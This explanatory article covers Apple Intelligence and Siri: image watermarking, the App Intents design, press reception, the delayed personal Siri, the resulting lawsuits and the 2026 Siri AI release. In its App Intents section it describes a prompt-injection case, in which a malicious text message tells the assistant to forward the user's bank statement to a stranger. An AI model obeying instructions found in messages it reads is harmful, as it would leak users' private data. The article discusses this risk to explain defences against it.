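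The mark also covers less than Apple first promised. Apple marks all images from Image Playground and photos changed with Extend or Spatial Reframing, but WinFuture reports that small Clean Up retouches remain unmarked. That exception is sensible if it covers only the removal of things like dust and water bottles, but it lets Apple decide which changes are small enough to leave unmarked.

A hidden mark is a poor substitute for the style limit. Anyone who receives a cartoon of a friend on the moon can see that it is a cartoon. Someone who receives a photorealistic version has to suspect it first and then upload it to Google's detector in a web browser, because Apple's Photos app cannot read the mark. If the detector finds a mark, the recipient still cannot tell whether the whole picture is artificial or someone only extended the sky. A negative result does not prove that the picture is real,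 since many other generators do not use SynthID and researchers have shown that watermarks can fail.

SynthID is more useful to a newsroom or a social network than to the friend. OpenAI and Nvidia use it too, so a platform could use one detector to check uploads for images made with several companies' tools, and show a visible label. If the large platforms did this routinely, the mark would come much closer to achieving Federighi's aim of making it clear what is real. The style limit never helped with pictures from other tools, which Giannandrea conceded were already easy to find.

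Apple has also begun to help people prove that their photos are genuine. The iPhone 18 Pro offers an "Apple reference image", according to IT之家's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026). The main camera marks the photo data as it captures it, and Apple's servers turn the result into an unalterable copy that the owner can use as proof. This could settle a dispute about a particular picture, but only if it was taken on a phone with this feature.

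### How an app declares an action

Apple limited the actions that the model could trigger in an app. An app uses the App Intents framework to declare actions that Siri and other parts of the system can carry out. For each action, or intent, the developer writes a name, a list of inputs and the code that performs it. Every input has a type that restricts what it accepts, such as a date, a choice from a fixed list, or an item like a photo or a draft email. Apple calls such items app entities, and a developer can add them to the semantic index so that Siri can find them.

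The declared actions go into what Apple calls the App Intents Toolbox. When the user asks for something, the model picks an action from the toolbox and fills in its inputs. The index supplies any personal item the request refers to.

People phrase the same request in many ways, and the old Siri handled this badly. Gruber gave the example of a friend who asked what time zone Las Vegas was in. Siri could not help, but it answered correctly without the final "in". Giannandrea called this brittleness and said that language models were much less prone to it. Apple also publishes schemas, standard templates for common actions, grouped into domains such as photos or mail. It describes these actions as "pre-defined, trained, and tested". Apple trains its model to recognise requests that fit the template, so a developer who follows it does not have to anticipate every phrase. Two domains were ready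 in June 2024, and Apple promised more later that year.

Suppose the owner of an iPhone has Darkroom, a photo editor, and says: "Apply a cinematic filter to the photo I took of Ian yesterday." With invented names for the intent and its inputs, the request breaks down like this:

| Words in the request | What they determine | What the system can accept |
|---|---|---|
| "Apply a … filter" | The intent, *apply filter* | An action that Darkroom has declared |
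| "cinematic" | The input *filter* | A filter on Darkroom's list |
| "the photo I took of Ian yesterday" | The input *photo* | A photo in the library |

The first two rows are fairly easy because the model chooses from short lists. For the third, the system has to identify Ian's face, work out yesterday's date and search for photos that match both. It then passes the chosen photo and filter to Darkroom, where the app's own code, rather than the language model, makes the edit.

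### What the types can and cannot catch

This design rules out some of the errors people worry about in chatbots. The model cannot carry out an action that no app offers, and if it generates the name of a nonexistent filter, such as "Hollywood", Darkroom has no matching filter to apply. The developer also knows what kinds of input to expect and can test the code with them.

But a type check can only confirm that the input is a photo. If the owner took four pictures of Ian yesterday, or knows two Ians, the wrong photo will also pass. So will any Alex in the contacts when the request is "send this to Alex". Mistakes matter more for some actions than others, since the owner can undo a filter but not an email that someone has already read. AppleInsider also lists buying a game in the PlayStation app among the possible intents. Developers can use App Intents to make the system ask which item the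 user meant or request confirmation. Each question makes a mistake less likely but takes up some of the time that Siri was supposed to save.

Text from other people is a harder problem. In the keynote, Kelsey Peterson imagined a friend texting his new address and the user telling Siri to add it to his contact card. The model has to read the message to do that, and a malicious message could follow the address with a request to forward the user's latest bank statement to a stranger. Because the model receives the user's request and the message together as text, it may mistake the message for a command. When Apple's small model followed instructions in a message it was meant to summarise, the likely result was a bad summary, but an assistant that can send email might send the statement to the stranger.

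Typed inputs do little to stop this attack, because forwarding an email is a legitimate action, the statement is a real document and the stranger's address is valid. Asking the owner before anything leaves the device helps more, as does keeping the assistant out of sensitive apps. WinFuture reports that since iOS 27.2, users outside the EU and mainland China have had a single setting to exclude apps from Siri, search and suggestions.

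Apple never confined Siri entirely to its templates. It told developers in 2024 that Siri would also be able to choose any item from an app's menus, with no extra work from them. By the time the in-app actions reached users with Siri AI in September 2026, Apple had also given its Passwords app the ability to navigate websites, sign in and replace a weak password for the user, although an ordinary web page has no tested list of actions. Federighi rejected the description of the new Siri as a "bolted-on chatbot", according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026). The new Siri is certainly more closely tied to the phone than a chatbot in a separate window, but it accepts the same open-ended questions that Apple had kept away from its own models in 2024.

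## How the press and analysts judged the announcement, then and since

Most early verdicts on Apple Intelligence were favourable, but they were based on a keynote that Apple had recorded in advance. Nobody outside the company could use the features that week.

### The first week

Ben Thompson, who analyses technology companies' strategies in his newsletter Stratechery, made the fullest case for Apple. He argued that a phone holds more information about its owner than any other device, so Apple could offer help that no rival could match. He thought models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got things wrong because they were meant to cover every subject, while Apple mostly had to deal with material already on the phone. He wrote that it "almost seems unfair" that Apple had found a problem that was very useful to solve, open only to Apple, and "safe" for its reputation.

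The ChatGPT integration fit the same argument. Thompson thought that large models were becoming interchangeable and that Apple controlled access to the customers that model makers wanted. He suspected that Apple was not paying OpenAI.

Thompson cheerfully admitted that he had an interest in being right, because he had argued in an article before the keynote that Apple's timing was good. He also qualified his praise with "assuming it delivers on what it showed". He had considered the risk that Apple's models would give embarrassing answers, and they later produced false news summaries. But Apple embarrassed itself more by failing to meet his condition, because it had advertised an assistant it could not finish.

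Goldman (2024), in *Apple’s big AI announcements were all about AI*, read Federighi's closing phrase, "AI for the rest of us", as an offer to the billions of people who don't care about models or datasets and want something easy and private that "just works". She compared the rebranding of artificial intelligence as Apple Intelligence to a mild soap for sensitive skin. But she warned that big technology companies often promise more in demonstrations than their products deliver. Apple had given few details about where its data came from or how it would handle false output, and she added that a safe and secure system is not necessarily accurate.

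Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at Forrester, was less enthusiastic. He told the Associated Press that the features put Apple level with its peers but not clearly ahead of them. Elon Musk attacked the ChatGPT integration on security grounds. The press had little chance to question Apple, and heise online contrasted the friendly talk after the keynote with a 2007 session at which Steve Jobs and two colleagues took questions for 15 minutes. It was unclear whether Apple had dictated the questions to the host it had hired for the talk.

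Apple's shares fell 1.9% to $193.12 on 10 June, the day of the announcement, then rose 7.3% to $207.15 on 11 June, a record close at the time. Erik Woodring's team at Morgan Stanley expected the features to make people replace their iPhones sooner, and Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush predicted an unusually large wave of upgrades. These forecasts were plausible, since almost every iPhone owner would need a new phone to run Apple Intelligence. But they were about sales, and the share price is very little evidence of whether the features worked.

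### The airport demonstration

Kelsey Peterson began with the Siri features planned for that autumn. She asked for the weather at Muir Beach, corrected herself to Muir Woods, and had Siri schedule a hike "there" without repeating the name. She then presented the personal features, which were due "over the course of the next year".

Her last example set the expectations for Siri. She asked viewers to imagine that she was collecting her mother from the airport and needed to work out the timing:

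1. She asked when the flight would land. Siri took the flight details from an email her mother had sent and combined them with live flight tracking.
2. She asked about the lunch plan. Siri found a reservation that her mother had mentioned in a text and that Peterson had never put in her calendar.
3. She asked how long it would take to get "there" from the airport. Siri had to understand that she meant the restaurant.

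Peterson said that this would have taken her minutes of switching between Mail, Messages and Maps, and probably a call to her mother.

Apple worded its keynote more carefully than many people remember. Peterson introduced the example by saying Siri "is going to be able to" help, and Federighi had earlier said "we are designing" the system to carry out hundreds of actions. Neither promised the personal Siri for the autumn. But once the example started, Peterson switched to the present tense and described what Siri "actually" does. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the feature existed and was nearly finished.

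Reviewers soon got to try other parts of Apple Intelligence. A developer beta at the end of July 2024 included Writing Tools, summaries and Siri's new look, and later versions added the image generator and ChatGPT. Outside developers could not test the personal Siri until 8 June 2026, so earlier reviews covered only the smaller features.

### The delay

Apple advertised the personal Siri before it was ready. In one commercial for the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri found it in her calendar.

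On 7 March 2025 Apple told John Gruber, the blogger who had interviewed Federighi and Giannandrea after the keynote, that the features would take longer than it had thought and that it now expected to release them "in the coming year". Apple also withdrew its advertisements, which Juli Clover of MacRumors noted had already run for several months (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*). Later that month Apple moved responsibility for Siri from Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset.

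At the next WWDC, on 9 June 2025, Federighi gave the subject a few sentences. He said the work "needed more time to reach our high quality bar" and that Apple would share more "in the coming year", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Apple's WWDC event goes big on design, but says less on AI* (2025). Patrick McGee, a Financial Times reporter and author of a book about Apple, was not sure that Apple was even among the top five companies in AI. Carolina Milanesi of the analysis firm Creative Strategies called AI a marathon in which the pace changes almost every month, and said Apple was far from out of it.

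That patience was reasonable, but the phrase "over the course of the next year" implied a deadline of about June 2025, which Apple missed by 15 months.

### Was the demonstration real?

Gruber responded to the delay with an angry essay on his site, Daring Fireball. He argued that the press should have noticed that Apple never demonstrated the personal Siri live, either in June 2024, when its staff showed journalists several of the other features working, or when the iPhone 16 came out. Apple had shown only a video, so outsiders had no evidence that the feature existed in any usable form. Gruber blamed himself for missing this, and blamed Apple for damaging the credibility it had earned by usually shipping what it showed.

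Federighi answered this in interviews after the 2025 keynote. He said Apple had planned two versions of Siri's underlying architecture. The first was working as the 2024 conference approached, and Apple was confident it could release it by December or, failing that, the following spring. Engineers spent months improving it, but it never became reliable enough. They decided to move to the second, more thoroughly rebuilt architecture, and Apple announced the delay. Federighi denied that the demonstration was faked and said Apple had filmed real software that used a language model and searched personal data.

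The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2025 that members of the Siri team had not seen working versions of the features before the keynote. Kessler Topaz, a law firm representing shareholders who are suing Apple, alleges on its case page, *Apple, Inc*, that the company "barely possessed a working prototype" and showed video mock-ups of technology that did not exist.

Federighi's account and Gruber's criticism can both be true. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that a senior Siri manager had told staff the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. If errors were independent, Siri would answer all three of Peterson's questions correctly about 51% of the time at the higher rate and about 30% at the lower. Apple could therefore have filmed an honest demonstration on prepared data after a few attempts, even if the software was still far from ready for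 millions of people with different mailboxes.

So even if Federighi's denial is completely accurate, it answers the charge of fakery better than it answers Gruber's criticism. If Apple had given sceptical journalists a live demonstration and let them make a few requests, it would have exposed the problem in June 2024 and avoided the suspicion that followed.

### Advertising complaints and lawsuits

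The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, reviewed Apple's website and published its findings in April 2025. Apple had put the words "Available Now" above a list of Apple Intelligence features, although some of them were not yet available when the iPhone 16 went on sale. The division recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

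Peter Landsheft filed a class action on behalf of iPhone buyers in March 2025, and the court later combined it with similar cases. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had marketed AI capabilities that did not exist and would not exist for years, according to Miller's *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid* (2026). Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle. After a hearing on 8 July, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

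The settlement covers eligible iPhones bought in the United States between 10 June 2024, the day of the keynote, and 29 March 2025. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. They can expect $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. The court still has to give final approval. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reports that the court has brought that step forward from September 2027 to February.

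Manton Reece, a software developer whom Tsai quotes, guessed that the lawyers would take a quarter of the $250 million fund, or $62.5 million. The remaining $187.5 million would pay $25 each for 7.5 million phones, or $95 each for just under 2 million. Tsai thought $25 was little consolation to someone who had spent over $800 on a phone for a feature it lacked. But he was not sure what would be fairer, since people who return a phone after a year have usually got rid of their old one.

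The shareholders' case continues despite the settlement, which is not a finding that Apple misled anyone. South Korea's National Pension Service leads the case and filed a 215-page complaint in January 2026, naming Federighi and Peterson as defendants alongside Apple, Cook and two finance chiefs. The pension service also accuses Apple of misrepresenting how it complied with a court order about its App Store, a separate matter.

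To win their Siri claim under US securities law, the shareholders must show that the defendants misled investors knowingly or recklessly, so the claim depends on what Apple knew in June 2024. Apple argues that there is no proof it knew then that the two features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac. Federighi's account that the first architecture worked, but not well enough, supports this defence, though evidence that his engineers had no working version would undermine it.

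The shareholders' lawyers also do not always describe Apple's promise accurately. Kessler Topaz writes that Apple said the Siri features would launch with the iPhone 16 in the autumn of 2024, but Peterson said the personal features would arrive over the following year. An earlier shareholder complaint, filed by Bernstein Litowitz (2025), matches the keynote more closely, describing a promise for the first half of 2025. On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, and both sides have finished their written arguments on that request.

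### Siri AI arrives

Apple presented the personal Siri for the second time on 8 June 2026, now under the name Siri AI and with models built with Google. Bonifacic's (2026) headline, *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024*, linked it to the original announcement. Apple released Siri AI to the public in English on 14 September 2026, still labelled a beta, and added more languages on 26 October.

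| Promise in June 2024 | Promised date | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools, notification summaries, typed requests to Siri | Autumn 2024 | 28 October 2024 |
| ChatGPT in Siri and Writing Tools | By the end of 2024 | 11 December 2024 |
| Image Playground and custom emoji | Between autumn 2024 and mid-2025 | 11 December 2024 |
| Priority notifications at the top of the list | Between autumn 2024 and mid-2025 | 31 March 2025 |
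| Siri understands and acts on what is on the screen | By about June 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Siri acts inside and across apps | By about June 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Siri finds facts in the owner's messages, mail and files | By about June 2025 | 14 September 2026 |

Apple delivered everything on time except the three features meant to make Siri personal, which were the closest to what Cook and Federighi had called the point of the system.

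The delayed Siri does more than Apple promised in 2024. It also answers general questions from the web, drafts text from scratch and keeps past conversations in its own app. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 16, so people who bought those phones for the personal Siri and kept them could eventually use it. Apple reserves the more expressive voices and the improved dictation for newer devices with more memory. Personal context works with other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search system.

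Most such buyers in Europe are still waiting for Siri AI, which launched in the European Union on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) lists the watch among the supported devices, but Apple's release excludes it. Apple withheld Siri AI entirely in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements.

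The European dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. Apple says regulators want any company's assistant to be able to read messages, make purchases and act in any app, with almost no limits. Apple proposed an intermediary that would let rival assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but says the European Commission refused. Federighi blamed the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively".

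This account comes from only one side of the negotiation. Apple describes a real danger, since attackers can hijack an assistant that reads messages from other people, but the danger applies to Siri AI too. Apple can reasonably answer that it can test and restrict its own assistant more easily than someone else's. Even so, the proposed timetable would have given Siri up to 18 months of access that its rivals lacked, which is the kind of advantage the law is meant to prevent.

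Early reviewers mostly liked Siri AI where it was available. Christoffel (2026) praised it after a month with the beta in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" that would probably be a massive success and a serious threat to OpenAI. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found it practical but plain.

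These three reviewers used test versions, and "a much better Siri" is a modest standard given how people talked about the old one. After the public release, the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) presents the results as a long list of things that work. A test of that size is much better evidence than a three-question film, but Pogue chose the requests himself, and a list of different tasks cannot show how often Siri answers the same kind of question correctly for different people.
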